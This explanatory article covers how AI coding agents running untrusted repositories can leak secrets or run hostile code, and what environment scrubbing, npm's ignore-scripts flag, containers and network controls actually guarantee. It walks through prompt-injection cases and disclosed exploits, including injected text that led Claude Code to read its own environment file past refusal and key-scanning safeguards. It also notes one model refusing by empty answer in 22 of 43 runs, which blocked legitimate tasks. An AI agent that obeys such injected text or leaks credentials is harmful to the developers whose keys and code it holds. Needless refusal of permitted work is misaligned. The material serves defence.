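# What environment scrubbing, script-disabling flags, containers and network controls guarantee when an AI agent runs an untrusted repository

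## How an untrusted repository gets its code run

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a source-code repository and runs commands and other tools to complete a task, such as fixing a bug. Much of the code it works on comes from strangers. For example, a developer finds a library on GitHub and asks the agent to get it working. The agent downloads the project, installs its dependencies (the outside packages it needs), builds it and runs its tests. Each of those steps can run code the developer has never read, often on a machine that also holds the developer's passwords, keys and private work. An untrusted repository is one whose authors may be hostile. The term also covers its dependencies, configuration files and text.

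Four defences are common. Environment scrubbing removes secrets from the environment variables the agent passes to the programs it starts. Script-disabling flags stop a package manager, the tool that fetches and installs dependencies, from running the install scripts that packages include. A container gives the code inside it its own restricted view of files, processes and the network. Egress control limits the network addresses the code can reach. These defences constrain different code and protect different things, so it isn't useful to describe an agent simply as sandboxed or not.

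### From clone to patch

OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes how a task runs. Codex creates a container and checks out the repository, which means copying its files at a chosen version. It runs a setup script, typically to install dependencies, and then applies the user's network settings. The model then works in a loop in which it runs terminal commands, edits code, runs checks and tries to validate the result. At the end, the user sees a diff (a list of the changed lines) and can turn it into a pull request (a proposal to merge the change into the project).

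An agent on a developer's own laptop does much the same, but without a container unless somebody has set one up. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that such agents run command-line tools with the user's permissions and execute arbitrary code by design. An agent needs to execute code so that it can run the tests and tell whether its patch works.

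The repository can also influence which commands the agent runs. If it contains a file named AGENTS.md, Codex looks there for the project's test commands, so the strangers who wrote the code also supply the instructions for running it.

Repository content can execute at six stages:

1. Opening: an editor or agent acts on the project's settings as it loads the folder.
2. Installing: the package manager fetches dependencies and may run commands that they carry.
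3. Building: build tools follow the project's own build instructions.
4. Testing: a test runner loads and executes the project's test files.
5. Running: the agent starts the finished program to see what it does.
6. Later use of the output: a person or tool outside the original session runs a file that the session left behind.

Opening an untrusted repository in a code editor can run its code, even if the developer only meant to look at it. *Workspace Trust*, the documentation for a safety feature of Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code, lists several ways this can happen. Task definitions are stored in the repository, some settings name programs for the editor to start, and a terminal may execute files that it finds in the folder. The editor's Restricted Mode disables or limits these features until the user marks the folder as trusted. It also disables AI agents, so a developer who wants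 an agent to work on the repository must first leave Restricted Mode. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, records two flaws in Anthropic's agent Claude Code, both since repaired, that allowed a repository to run code or leak API keys before the user had confirmed any trust.

Opening a project can trigger a build. When Visual Studio, Microsoft's older development environment, loads a project, it runs partial builds to work out the project's structure. Microsoft (2021) announced a mode for browsing and editing untrusted code without those builds, explaining that for threat evaluation, "building code is equivalent to execution".

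During installation, the problem is delegation. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes how the developer delegates to the agent, which takes an installation command from the project's files. The package manager then looks up the named package in an index, a public catalogue, and the code that comes back runs in the developer's environment. Even when the connection is authenticated and the package's cryptographic fingerprint is fixed in advance, nobody in this chain compares the package's name, source and version with what the developer intended.

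### Hostile code and hostile text

A repository can do harm through the text a model reads or the code a machine executes. Hostile code needs nothing from the model except an ordinary command that runs it. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, includes a respectable-looking repository whose modules carry out an attack when another program imports them. A filter that searches prompts for suspicious instructions doesn't stop this attack, because the model never has to read the hostile code for it to run.

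In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a model will read it, to make the model execute something on the attacker's instructions. NVIDIA notes that such text can sit in pull requests, in a project's change history or in the instruction files that agents read for guidance. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far. Nothing in that process enforces a boundary between the instructions of the person in charge and the data the model is meant to work on. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully mitigate the flaw.

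A plain installation instruction that names the wrong package is enough to turn an attack through text into an attack through code, because an agent that follows the instruction installs the package and runs its code. The text need not be hidden or sound like an order.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but an agent receives in full. They found 43 attacks, 19 of which tried to steal the agent's secrets. README files, which serve as a project's front page, are a closer comparison for somebody who clones a stranger's project. Four of the two million most-starred repositories had a README that carried an attack, and a sample of 250,000 new repositories had none. These counts are lower bounds because they leave out visible text, code, commit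 messages and agent instruction files, which are natural places to address a coding agent.

Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks against five models, with imitation tools that recorded each requested action without performing it. Four models never followed an injected instruction. The fifth, a small, fast model, did so in eight cases, or 19%. Each model gave only one response per attack, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would handle an attacker who can rewrite and retry. One of the four resistant models refused by returning no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, which blocked the legitimate task along with the attack.

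Models are worse at screening out hostile code. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted code in 20 real repositories that tried to send a dummy secret to a test server. They then gave Codex, running GPT-5.4 with permission to do everything without asking, ordinary tasks in those repositories. They counted an attack as successful when the server received the secret.

| Job given to the agent | Share of runs in which the secret left |
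|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

The planted code was in a configuration file for the install job and in a test file for the other three, so the cleanest comparison is between running tests and fixing a bug. A test file was far more dangerous when the user had asked the agent to run it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents told to run tests treat test files as something to run and don't audit them. Written security rules produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful thefts, often because the warning came after the code had run.

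The reason a command ran makes little difference to the defences below the model. Rashidi argues that even a perfectly well-behaved model can execute something dangerous, and that an attacker who has fooled the model gains nothing if the surrounding system blocks the action. However, hostile text can also steer the agent's own tools, such as its file editor or web client, and these may run outside the restrictions that apply to the commands the agent starts.

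### Processes, accounts and the kernel

A process is a running program with its own memory. Linux gives each process an identifying number when it is created, as the manual page *credentials(7)* describes. A process that starts another is the parent, and the new one is its child. When an agent runs a project's tests, it typically starts a command shell, which starts the test runner, which may start children of its own.

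An environment variable is a "name=value" string that a process carries, and programs commonly read settings and passwords from these variables. According to the manual page *environ(7)*, a child process inherits a copy of its parent's environment. A secret in the agent's environment therefore reaches the shell, the test runner and every test unless someone removes it first.

Every process runs under a user account, which the system checks when deciding which files the process may open. A child process normally keeps its parent's account. The system has no separate account for untrusted code, so a test file from an untrusted repository runs under the developer's account.

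The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and enforces permissions. A system call is a request from a process to the kernel, for example to open a file, start a program or connect to a network address. A process can compute in its own memory without system calls, but it ordinarily needs them to access files or the network.

The kernel is a good place to put a restriction because rules enforced by the operating system cover every process in the sandbox, however it started. An agent can inspect a command before starting it, but NVIDIA warns that the agent cannot see what a child process does once that process has control. A permitted command can therefore start a forbidden one without the agent's knowledge.

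### What counts as a guarantee

A guarantee means that a given effect cannot occur, whatever program runs, provided that named components work correctly. The program may have been written by someone who studied the defence in order to get around it. The components have to work because no software defence holds if the software enforcing it is broken.

Four questions bring out the content of any such statement:

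1. Which code does it constrain?
2. Which resource does it protect?
3. Which component must work correctly?
4. What remains reachable?

Ordinary file permissions give a narrow guarantee. If two people share a computer and the second denies everyone else access to a file, no process running under the first person's account can read it, provided that the kernel checks permissions correctly and no program with greater rights hands over the contents. Those processes can still reach the whole network and everything else the first account can open, including the first person's own files.

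A measure that only stops common attacks works differently, by recognising known bad inputs. David C contrasts this with the defence against SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form ends up as part of a database command. Parameterised queries keep the text separate from the command, so the database engine cannot interpret it as an instruction, whatever it contains. Blocking a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" gives a language model no comparable protection, because an attacker can keep rewording the request.

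Lists of forbidden commands have the same weakness. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, an automated system that uses a language model to propose ways around real lists and tests them in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 lists from GitHub were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Such lists may still be worth having, since they stop accidents and careless attackers, but they are not a guarantee because their success rate depends on who is attacking.

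A perfect test score is not a guarantee by itself either. The Open Agent Passport, another system in Rashidi's survey, checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. With a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%, assuming the checking framework itself remained uncompromised. That assumption is the answer to the third question, and readers need it to interpret the result.

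The fourth is the easiest to forget. In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) compare 14 sandbox products for the security company Pillar, and ask both what a sandbox isolates code from and what is inside the sandbox with the code. They argue that a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, is not meaningfully more secure than a container if both hold the same cloud credentials. Even if the isolation holds, untrusted code inside the sandbox can reach the credentials.

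### The example machine

In this example, a developer has a Linux laptop with one ordinary user account. The developer has cloned a stranger's JavaScript library into the working directory of a private project, and asks a coding agent to install the library, run its tests and adapt the project to use it. The agent runs in a terminal under the developer's account. The laptop holds seven things worth protecting.

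| Asset | Where it is | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud key | The environment variable AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY | With the matching key identifier, use the developer's Amazon cloud account |
| Database password | Inside the address in the environment variable DATABASE_URL | Read or alter the data, if the database is reachable |
| Package-registry token | A file in the home directory | Publish packages in the developer's name, if the token allows publishing |
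| SSH agent socket | A local connection point open to the developer's programs | Log in to other machines as the developer |
| Model API key | The coding agent's own process | Use the model at the developer's expense |
| Private source code | The working directory | Copy it |
| Integrity of the host's files | Start-up files, installed tools and other files outside the working directory | Plant code that runs after the session ends |

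An SSH agent, which has nothing to do with AI, is a small program that holds the developer's login keys and signs with them on request. A process that can reach its socket can use the keys without reading them, so there may be no secret text to steal or delete. The private source code is hard to protect because the AI agent needs to read it to do the job. The last asset listed is not secret, and the danger is that untrusted code could write to it, whereas most of the others are at risk of being read.

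Without defences, a test file from the stranger's library inherits the first two assets and can open the third. It can connect to the SSH agent, read the private project and change any file that the developer's account can change. Whether it can get the model API key depends on how the agent handles the key. If the key arrived in an environment variable and the agent passes its environment on, the test file gets a copy. If the agent does not pass the key on, access depends on whether the kernel lets one process inspect another under the same account. The developer cannot withhold the key from the agent, which needs it for every call to its model.

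## Environment scrubbing

A coding agent can scrub the environment each time it starts a shell, an installer or a test runner, so that the new process does not inherit the agent's secrets. This requires no container or administrator rights, and often takes only a few lines in a settings file.

On Linux, a program runs another program through the execve system call, passing it a complete list of environment variables. Most programs pass on their own list unchanged, so children usually inherit everything, but an agent can scrub the environment by passing a shorter list. The kernel copies the list into the new program's memory, so if the agent later deletes a variable from its own environment, children that already received it still have it.

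The agent can filter environment variables with a denylist, which removes the variables it names, or an allowlist, which keeps only those it names. If the developer adds a secret under a name that nobody anticipated, a denylist passes it to the child process. An allowlist withholds it, but also withholds harmless variables that nobody anticipated, and some builds will fail without them.

Allowlists and denylists normally match variables by name without checking their values, so even an allowlist can let a secret through. For example, some companies put a username and password in HTTP_PROXY, the variable programs read to find the web proxy, so a developer who allows that variable also lets the password through.

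### Codex's filter, step by step

Codex has a setting called shell_environment_policy. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, it controls which variables Codex passes to any subprocess (child process) it launches. Codex applies up to five rules in order:

1. Inheritance: the option "inherit" chooses the starting list. The value "all" takes every variable that Codex has, "core" takes a small basic set, and "none" starts from an empty list.
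2. Default name filter: Codex can remove every variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, in capitals or not. The option for this, ignore_default_excludes, works backwards: "false" switches the filter on and "true" skips it.
3. Exclusions: Codex removes variables that match the user's own patterns, such as every name beginning with AWS_.
4. Overrides: Codex adds variables with values that the user has written into the settings.
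5. Inclusions: if the user has supplied an allowlist, Codex drops every variable that doesn't match it.

This order comes from the early September 2026 version of OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample settings file. *Sample Configuration*, the English edition from late May, states that the overrides "always win", which means they apply after the allowlist. The two orders give different results for an example in *Advanced Configuration* that starts with no variables, sets PATH and MY_FLAG, and allows only PATH and HOME. The child process gets only PATH under the September order, but also gets MY_FLAG under the May order. An allowlist stops an inherited secret under either order, so the discrepancy is more likely to break a build than to leak a key.

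A more serious difference between the editions is whether the name filter is on by default. It is on in the May edition, but in the September edition Codex skips it unless the user sets ignore_default_excludes to "false". OpenAI may have changed the program or only corrected its description. Both editions give "all" as the default for inheritance (early versions of Codex passed only the core set). If the September edition is right, Codex with its default settings therefore passes every variable it has to every command it runs. A developer can keep the filter on in either case by setting ignore_default_excludes to "false" explicitly.

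The contents of "core" are also a little uncertain. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (2026), a post on Vaughan's blog about Codex, lists PATH, HOME and TERM, which give the locations of programs and the user's files, and the type of terminal. An earlier post by Vaughan, *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, adds the user's name, the shell and language settings. None of these would normally hold a secret.

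A login shell can restore secrets that the filter removed, because it reads the user's personal start-up files, where developers often set their keys. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* shows that Codex allows login shells by default. Vaughan warns that an agent could request one and load secrets that the policy had excluded, and recommends disabling login shells. Codex also has an experimental option, off by default, that runs commands through the user's shell profile and carries the same risk.

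### What the guarantee covers

Environment scrubbing guarantees that a removed variable is absent from the child process's initial environment, so neither the child nor the programs it starts inherit the value. This holds only if the agent's filter matches the variable, the agent applies the filter to every process it starts, and no start-up file or later step sets the variable again.

That protects one copy of a secret. On the example machine, a filter on KEY, SECRET and TOKEN catches AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY, and also the matching identifier if the developer keeps it under the usual name, AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID. It misses the database password in DATABASE_URL, because that name contains none of the three words. The next table compares this filter with an allowlist of PATH and HOME, assuming that the developer has no other defence.

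| Asset | Filter on KEY, SECRET and TOKEN | Allowlist of PATH and HOME |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud key | Absent from the child's environment | Absent from the child's environment |
| Database password | Still present in DATABASE_URL | Absent from the child's environment |
| Package-registry token | Readable in its file | Readable in its file |
| SSH agent socket | Reachable, with its location still in a variable | Reachable by a process that finds it |
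| Model API key | Absent from the child's environment if its variable has a usual name | Absent from the child's environment |
| Private source code | Readable | Readable |
| Integrity of the host's files | Unprotected | Unprotected |

The allowlist removes SSH_AUTH_SOCK, the variable that holds the path to the SSH socket. But the socket is still on the disk, and the kernel lets any process under the developer's account connect to it.

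Codex users have a similar problem with the model key. The September settings file lists "file" as the default storage for Codex's login credentials, and *Advanced Configuration* places that file in Codex's folder in the home directory. If the credentials are stored there, a test that can read the home directory can read them, even if they were never in an environment variable. Codex can instead store them in the operating system's keyring, a protected store for passwords.

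A secret moved from a variable to a file therefore still needs a rule that stops the child process from opening that file. Codex's settings include such rules. However, Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for the university's own Codex users, warned that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer, whatever the configuration. The guide reports this as the university's experience, and it may be out of date, but developers should test a file rule with a dummy secret before relying on it.

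Malware looks for secrets in both environment variables and files. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects. An install script collected its own process's environment variables, along with GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, project settings files and cryptocurrency wallets. It also tried to use any AI coding tools on the machine to search for more files. Scrubbing would have removed the secrets from the environment variables but left the rest exposed, since a process can read an SSH key from a file regardless of which environment variables it has.

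### Tools and copies that the filter misses

Scrubbing only takes effect when an agent starts a child process, and agents do some things without starting one. Microsoft found a serious case of this in Claude Code in April 2026.

The setting was GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a temporary machine in response to events in a repository, such as a stranger opening an issue. Anthropic offers a version of Claude Code that runs there, for example to review proposed changes. Such a job reads text from strangers on a machine that may hold the project's secrets, including the key to which model usage is billed.

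Anthropic had prepared for hostile commands by supporting a scrubbed environment for Claude Code's Bash tool, which runs shell commands. The commands run inside Bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox that gives a process its own view of parts of the system. The variable CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB turns the scrubbing on. Microsoft reports that scrubbing turns on automatically for jobs that can be triggered by people without permission to change the repository.

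Scrubbing does not apply to the Read tool, which opens files for the model, because the tool is a function inside the Claude Code process and starts no child process. Linux presents each process's environment as a file under /proc, a directory of information about running processes. In a laboratory test where scrubbing was active and worked for Bash, Microsoft showed that injected text could lead the agent to read its own environment file with the Read tool. That file still contained the model key.

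In the same test, Microsoft got past two other safeguards: the model's tendency to refuse to reveal credentials, and a GitHub scanner that blanks out keys in public text. Both depend on recognising a key. Filters of this kind stop common attacks, but Microsoft had designed its request with them in mind.

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in version 2.1.128. The Read tool now blocks access to several sensitive files in /proc, regardless of the model's output. This closes the route Microsoft found, but the key remains in the process that runs the tool. The key is therefore protected only if the denylist is complete and every other tool in that process has an equivalent rule. Microsoft points out that if the Read tool had run in the same sandboxed subprocess as Bash, the key would not have been in its environment. That would be a stronger fix because it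 would not depend on anticipating each route to the key.

To speed up repeated commands, Codex saves a snapshot of the developer's shell to a file at the start of a session, including its exported variables (the ones that child processes inherit). OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists this feature as on by default. According to Vaughan, the code that wrote the snapshot left out only PWD and OLDPWD, which record the current and previous directories, and saved everything else as plain text, including cloud keys and database addresses.

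The policy described above filtered what Codex passed to subprocesses, but separate code wrote the snapshot. Vaughan attributes the gap to this separation. His post is one blogger's reading of the code and two bug reports from July 2026, so it is weaker evidence than Microsoft's test. The second report proposed a patch to extend name filters to the snapshot, and the fix was still pending when he wrote on 20 July.

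Vaughan suggests making the snapshot files readable only by their owner, but notes that this does not protect them from the agent and its helper programs, which run as the owner. A test from the stranger's library also runs as the owner. He also says Codex replays the snapshot into every subprocess, which would restore the removed variables if it happened after the filter ran. Vaughan maintains that the policy still keeps them out, but a developer can check by listing the names, but not the values, of the variables that a test command receives.

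Other agents also leave copies of secrets. Vaughan reports that Claude Code saves the contents of files it has read, including files containing secrets, in plain-text session records. He also cites research by the security company Netwrix that found login tokens and API keys in plain text on disk for five coding assistants. A secret that an agent has read may therefore remain on disk after the session ends.

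Environment scrubbing can also happen too late to protect secrets. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex makes secrets available to the setup script and removes them before the model starts work, which protects them from commands the model chooses later. But Codex also installs dependencies during setup, with network access. If the setup script installs an untrusted package that runs code at installation, that code can run while both the secrets and the network are available. Secrets are therefore safest when the setup script installs only packages that the developer trusts.

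### One account, many environments

The Read tool was part of the agent, but on an ordinary Linux laptop a child process can often do something similar by itself. The kernel normally lets one process read another's environment through /proc if both run under the same account and the process being read has no extra privileges. The agent and the test it launches both run under the developer's account, so the test can read the variables scrubbed from its own environment in the agent's.

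If the developer sets the cloud key when logging in, the editor, the terminal and many other programs may have inherited it, and scrubbing the environment of the agent's child processes does not remove those copies. Deleting a secret from the agent's own environment after the agent starts also does little, because Linux fills the /proc file from the memory that held the original list, and the usual way of deleting a variable does not erase the text there.

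A program can have the kernel block ordinary processes under the same account from inspecting it. If the agent does this, those processes can't read its environment, but they may still be able to read the editor's.

A separate user account provides a broader boundary. If the agent runs the tests under a second account with no administrator rights, the kernel prevents them from reading the environment of any of the developer's processes. Ordinary file permissions can also keep the second account out of the developer's home directory and away from the SSH socket. This takes some setup because the second account needs access to the working directory and will own the files it creates. The guarantee depends on the kernel's permission checks and on the developer setting the file permissions correctly.

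A process namespace, one of the mechanisms behind containers, gives a group of processes its own list of running processes. Code inside cannot see the agent or the editor in that list, so it has no /proc entry through which to read their environments. This works only if the sandbox also mounts a matching /proc, because the old one would still show the processes outside. A process namespace alone doesn't hide files, so it doesn't protect the registry token or a saved snapshot.

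With either of these in place, scrubbing comes closer to guaranteeing what a developer probably wants, which is that the child cannot obtain the variable's value from any process outside the sandbox. Without either, scrubbing stops a program that looks only at its own environment, but a program written to look further can get around it.

### Variables that a repository sets

Scrubbing addresses the environment variables that a trusted program passes to an untrusted one. A repository can also cause harm by supplying variables that a trusted program then acts on.

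Environment variables can change how programs run even when they contain no secrets. PATH lists the directories in which a shell looks for programs, so whoever controls it can make a familiar command name start a different program. LD_PRELOAD makes Linux load an extra code library into a program as it starts. NODE_OPTIONS changes the behavior of Node.js, the program that runs most JavaScript outside a browser. A filter that removes only variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names leaves all three in place.

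A child process cannot change its parent's environment variables, so a test that sets PATH affects only itself and the programs it starts. However, a repository can still set variables outside the sandbox if the agent, or another program running there, loads them from a file in the repository. Many projects keep such variables in a file called .env.

Codex had a flaw of this kind involving CODEX_HOME, the variable that tells it where to find its configuration. As Vaughan recounts, researchers at the security company Check Point disclosed in December 2025 that a .env file in a cloned repository could point CODEX_HOME at a location the attacker controlled. Codex then loaded the attacker's configuration, which could run commands. OpenAI fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-61260, in version 0.23.0. Removing secrets from the environment of child processes would not have prevented it, because Codex itself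 loaded the configuration.

Anthropic's *Environment variables* explains that a settings file checked into a repository can set variables for Claude Code, and that these values replace those the developer set in the shell. One such variable, ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, redirects model requests to another address. Companies use it to send requests through their own gateway, but the requests also carry the developer's API key, so an untrusted repository that sets the variable could send the key to an attacker. The agent must therefore apply the project's values only after the user has decided to trust the project. An organisation can also fix a value in its centrally managed settings, which override the project's.

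Codex ignores a project's configuration until the user trusts the project. OpenAI lists settings that even a trusted project cannot change, such as the model's address and Codex's notification commands. The list does not include shell_environment_policy, which suggests that a trusted repository could loosen the environment scrubbing for its own tests. A developer who wants Codex to work on a stranger's library should leave the library untrusted in Codex, so that the policy comes from the developer's own settings.

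An allowlist gives some protection against inherited variables of this kind, because it drops LD_PRELOAD and NODE_OPTIONS along with the secrets. Dropping PATH would break most builds, but the agent can replace the inherited value with a fixed list of system directories. To protect itself, the agent must also refuse to take variables from the repository for its own use.

### When scrubbing is worth using

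Scrubbing adds almost no overhead, and a variable kept out of the child process's environment cannot be leaked by code that reads only that environment. Such code is common. Some of it is hostile, but much of it is careless, such as a test that logs every variable when it fails, or an error reporter that attaches them to a crash report. The agent may then send the output to its model or copy it into a pull request.

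The main drawback is that scrubbing breaks tools. Vaughan describes users whose commands failed to log in to a service because Codex had removed a variable with TOKEN in its name, with no mention of the filter in the error message. Such failures tempt people to turn the filter off, which exposes every other variable too. It is safer to let through only the variable the command needs, with a credential that can do little harm if stolen. Microsoft recommends giving each token the fewest permissions the job requires and using a separate key for each job.

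For the stranger's library on the example machine, the better configuration is an allowlist that starts from an empty environment. The library's tests don't need the cloud key or the production database, so withholding both should cause the developer no problems. If a test does need a database, the developer can give it the address of an empty one with a throwaway password.

The developer can also start the agent from a terminal that never had the cloud key or the database password. The agent's file-reading tool and its snapshot then cannot pick up these secrets from the agent's environment. However, the editor may still hold copies that a process under the same account can read, and any start-up file that contains the secrets remains on the disk. The model key is harder to withhold because the agent uses it constantly, but a credential proxy can keep it out of the agent's process. The proxy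 runs outside the sandbox and adds the key to approved requests.

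## Flags that disable install scripts

Environment scrubbing limits the secrets that a new process inherits, while a script-disabling flag prevents a package manager from starting certain processes. The best-known such flag is ignore-scripts, an option of npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript. npm downloads packages from the public npm registry, where almost anyone can publish.

Every npm package has a manifest, package.json, that lists its name, version and dependencies. The manifest can also contain lifecycle scripts, commands that npm runs automatically at set moments, such as just after installation. Packages use them to compile code for the user's machine or to download extra programs. A lifecycle script runs with all the permissions of whoever started the installation, and it can come from a package the developer has never heard of. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How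 Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, cite earlier research in which an average npm package implicitly trusted 79 others.

In 2016, npm acknowledged in *Package install scripts vulnerability* that a package could use an install script to copy itself into other packages that its victim published. The company advised people to set ignore-scripts when installing packages they didn't trust, but warned that a malicious package could still do harm when someone later ran its code. It left scripts on by default because it thought their usefulness outweighed the risk of such worms, and they stayed on by default until July 2026.

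### What npm runs during an installation

Suppose the agent runs "npm install" in the folder of the stranger's library. npm's *scripts*, the documentation page for version 11, gives the order of the lifecycle scripts. The whole installation goes roughly as follows:

1. npm reads the library's manifest and its lockfile (a record of the exact version of every dependency), and downloads the packages it needs.
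2. If a dependency comes from a Git repository instead of the registry, npm makes a copy of that repository. If the copy has a "prepare" script, npm installs the dependency's own dependencies, runs the script and packs up the result.
3. npm unpacks all the packages into a folder called node_modules.
4. npm runs the "preinstall", "install" and "postinstall" scripts of the dependencies that have them.
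5. npm runs the library's own "preinstall", "install" and "postinstall" scripts, and then its "prepare" script.

A package from the registry doesn't need its "prepare" script during installation, because it ran on the publisher's machine before the upload. A Git dependency arrives as source code, so npm has to run the script on the developer's laptop.

Step 4 can also run a command that no manifest declares. If a package contains a file named binding.gyp and has no "preinstall" or "install" script, npm runs node-gyp, a tool that compiles native code such as C++. A reviewer who searches manifests for install scripts will miss these builds.

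### What ignore-scripts suppresses

| Command | When npm runs it | With ignore-scripts set |
|---|---|---|
| A dependency's "preinstall", "install" and "postinstall" | After unpacking the packages | Skipped |
| Implicit native build | In place of a missing "install" script | Skipped |
| A Git dependency's "prepare" | Before packing the copied repository | Some older versions of npm ran it anyway |
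| The project's own install scripts and "prepare" | At the end of a plain "npm install" | Skipped |
| "test", "start" and other scripts that the user asks for by name | When the user asks | Still runs |
| "pretest", "posttest" and similar | Before and after a script that the user asked for | Skipped |

The exception for tests matters most to a coding agent. According to npm's version 12 documentation, "npm test" still runs the project's test command when ignore-scripts is set, and skips only the pretest and posttest scripts. With the flag set, npm's install-test command installs the project without running lifecycle scripts, then runs whatever the repository defines as its test.

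The ignore-scripts flag guarantees that npm will not run the install scripts that packages declare, provided npm applies the flag correctly and nothing overrides it. Hostile code that starts in some other way can still reach every asset on the example machine that it could have reached without the flag. The guarantee also doesn't cover other ways for npm to run a repository's code during installation. For example, npm 12 introduced .npm-extension, a file that lets a project supply code to adjust its dependencies' manifests. The flag disables that file too, but only because npm's developers extended it to do so.

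A hostile repository may also be able to switch the flag off. In npm, a value set on the command line overrides one from an environment variable, and both override the project's settings file, .npmrc. The project's file in turn overrides the user's own settings file. One of the two methods in npm's 2016 advisory stores ignore-scripts in the user's file, so a hostile repository's .npmrc that sets the opposite value would override it.

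Passing `--ignore-scripts` on the command line is safest, but an agent writes its own commands and may omit the flag. The developer can set the environment variable `npm_config_ignore_scripts` to "true" for every process the agent starts, which overrides the repository's `.npmrc`. If the agent uses an environment allowlist, the developer may need to add the variable so that the agent doesn't filter it out.

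### PackageGate

By January 2026, `ignore-scripts` had become standard advice. In November 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud had spread through install scripts and compromised more than 700 npm packages. Security teams responded by disabling scripts and storing lockfiles with their code, so that later installations would use the same versions.

Koi, a security company, tested this advice and found six flaws in four JavaScript package managers, which it published as PackageGate. Four of the flaws could let code run even with scripts disabled, and two weakened lockfiles.

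npm's flaw concerned configuration. To fetch a Git dependency, npm starts a separate program, Git, and one of npm's settings specifies which program to use. npm also read the .npmrc file inside a Git dependency it had copied. A hostile dependency could therefore make npm start a program of the attacker's choosing the next time it needed Git. npm launched no lifecycle script, so the flag did what its documentation described, and the stranger's code ran anyway.

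| Package manager | Which boundary failed | First response |
|---|---|---|
| npm | A Git dependency's settings could choose the program that npm ran as Git | Closed the report without a fix |
| pnpm | The block on scripts covered building packages but not fetching Git dependencies | Fixed in under two weeks |
| vlt | A faulty check on file paths let a package write outside its own folder | Fixed in eight days |
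| Bun | The list of trusted packages matched names but not where a package came from | Fixed within three weeks |

Bun used to run scripts for any package whose name was on a built-in list of 366, so a package from any source could get its scripts run by using one of those names. Bun now applies the list only to packages from npm, according to *Lifecycle scripts*.

Koi reported the npm flaw on 26 November 2025. npm closed the report as "Informative" on 5 December, saying that the behavior was intentional and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. Koi objected that npm's bug bounty program listed script execution despite ignore-scripts as a focus area. Koi asked several times for a second look and got no reply.

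npm's answer is defensible if the flag promises only to suppress declared scripts. But many users took it to mean that installation would run no code from a package, and the wording of the bug bounty program encouraged that reading. Koi sells a product that watches packages during installation, so it has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of free defences. However, the other three projects accepted its findings and repaired their software.

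The two lockfile flaws were in pnpm and vlt. A lockfile normally stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each package, and the installation fails if the package's contents have changed. For packages downloaded from an arbitrary web address, these two tools stored only the address, so the server could send harmless code to a reviewer and hostile code to someone else. Koi had already seen a campaign with more than 86,000 downloads use such dependencies to hide malicious code from scanners.

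### What npm 12 blocks and what it still runs

GitHub, which owns npm, changed the defaults in version 12. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) set out the plan in June, and GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced the finished release in July. Unless the user or the project allows them, npm 12 blocks:

- the "preinstall", "install" and "postinstall" scripts of dependencies
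- implicit native builds
- the "prepare" scripts of dependencies that come from Git, a local file or a linked folder
- Git dependencies themselves, including those that another dependency asks for
- dependencies from remote web addresses, although packages hosted at the registry's own address still install.

npm introduced the block on Git dependencies in response to PackageGate. GitHub said in its June announcement that the block closes a route by which a Git dependency's .npmrc could replace the Git program even with ignore-scripts set. npm had described this behavior as intentional six months earlier. The fix is to not fetch Git dependencies, so a developer who turns them back on should assume that the route is open again.

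npm still allows dependencies from local archives and folders but blocks their scripts. More importantly, npm 12 still runs the project's own scripts, as Robert (2026) notes in a comparison of package managers. According to npm's release notes, the project's "preinstall" script now runs before npm installs the dependencies.

That default suits a developer who wrote the project and distrusts its dependencies, but it is a poor fit for an untrusted repository. When the agent runs "npm install" inside a stranger's library, npm treats the library as the project and runs its "preinstall", "postinstall" and "prepare" scripts. npm would block those scripts if the agent instead added the library to the developer's private project as a dependency. But an agent that wants to run the library's tests will probably run "npm install" in the library's folder first.

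An untrusted repository can arrive with its dependencies' install scripts already approved, because npm 12 records approvals in the allowScripts field of the project's package.json, and developers are supposed to commit that list with their code. The repository's .npmrc can also allow Git dependencies. Setting ignore-scripts on the command line overrides every approval, and setting allow-git and allow-remote to "none" there overrides the .npmrc.

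The approval system is more useful when the developer trusts the project's author. After an installation, npm lists the packages whose scripts it skipped. According to npm's documentation, an approval normally covers only the version the developer reviewed, so a hijacked later version does not inherit it. npm matches approvals to a package's source rather than its declared name, which avoids the mistake in Bun's old list. A stricter setting makes the installation fail if any script still needs a decision.

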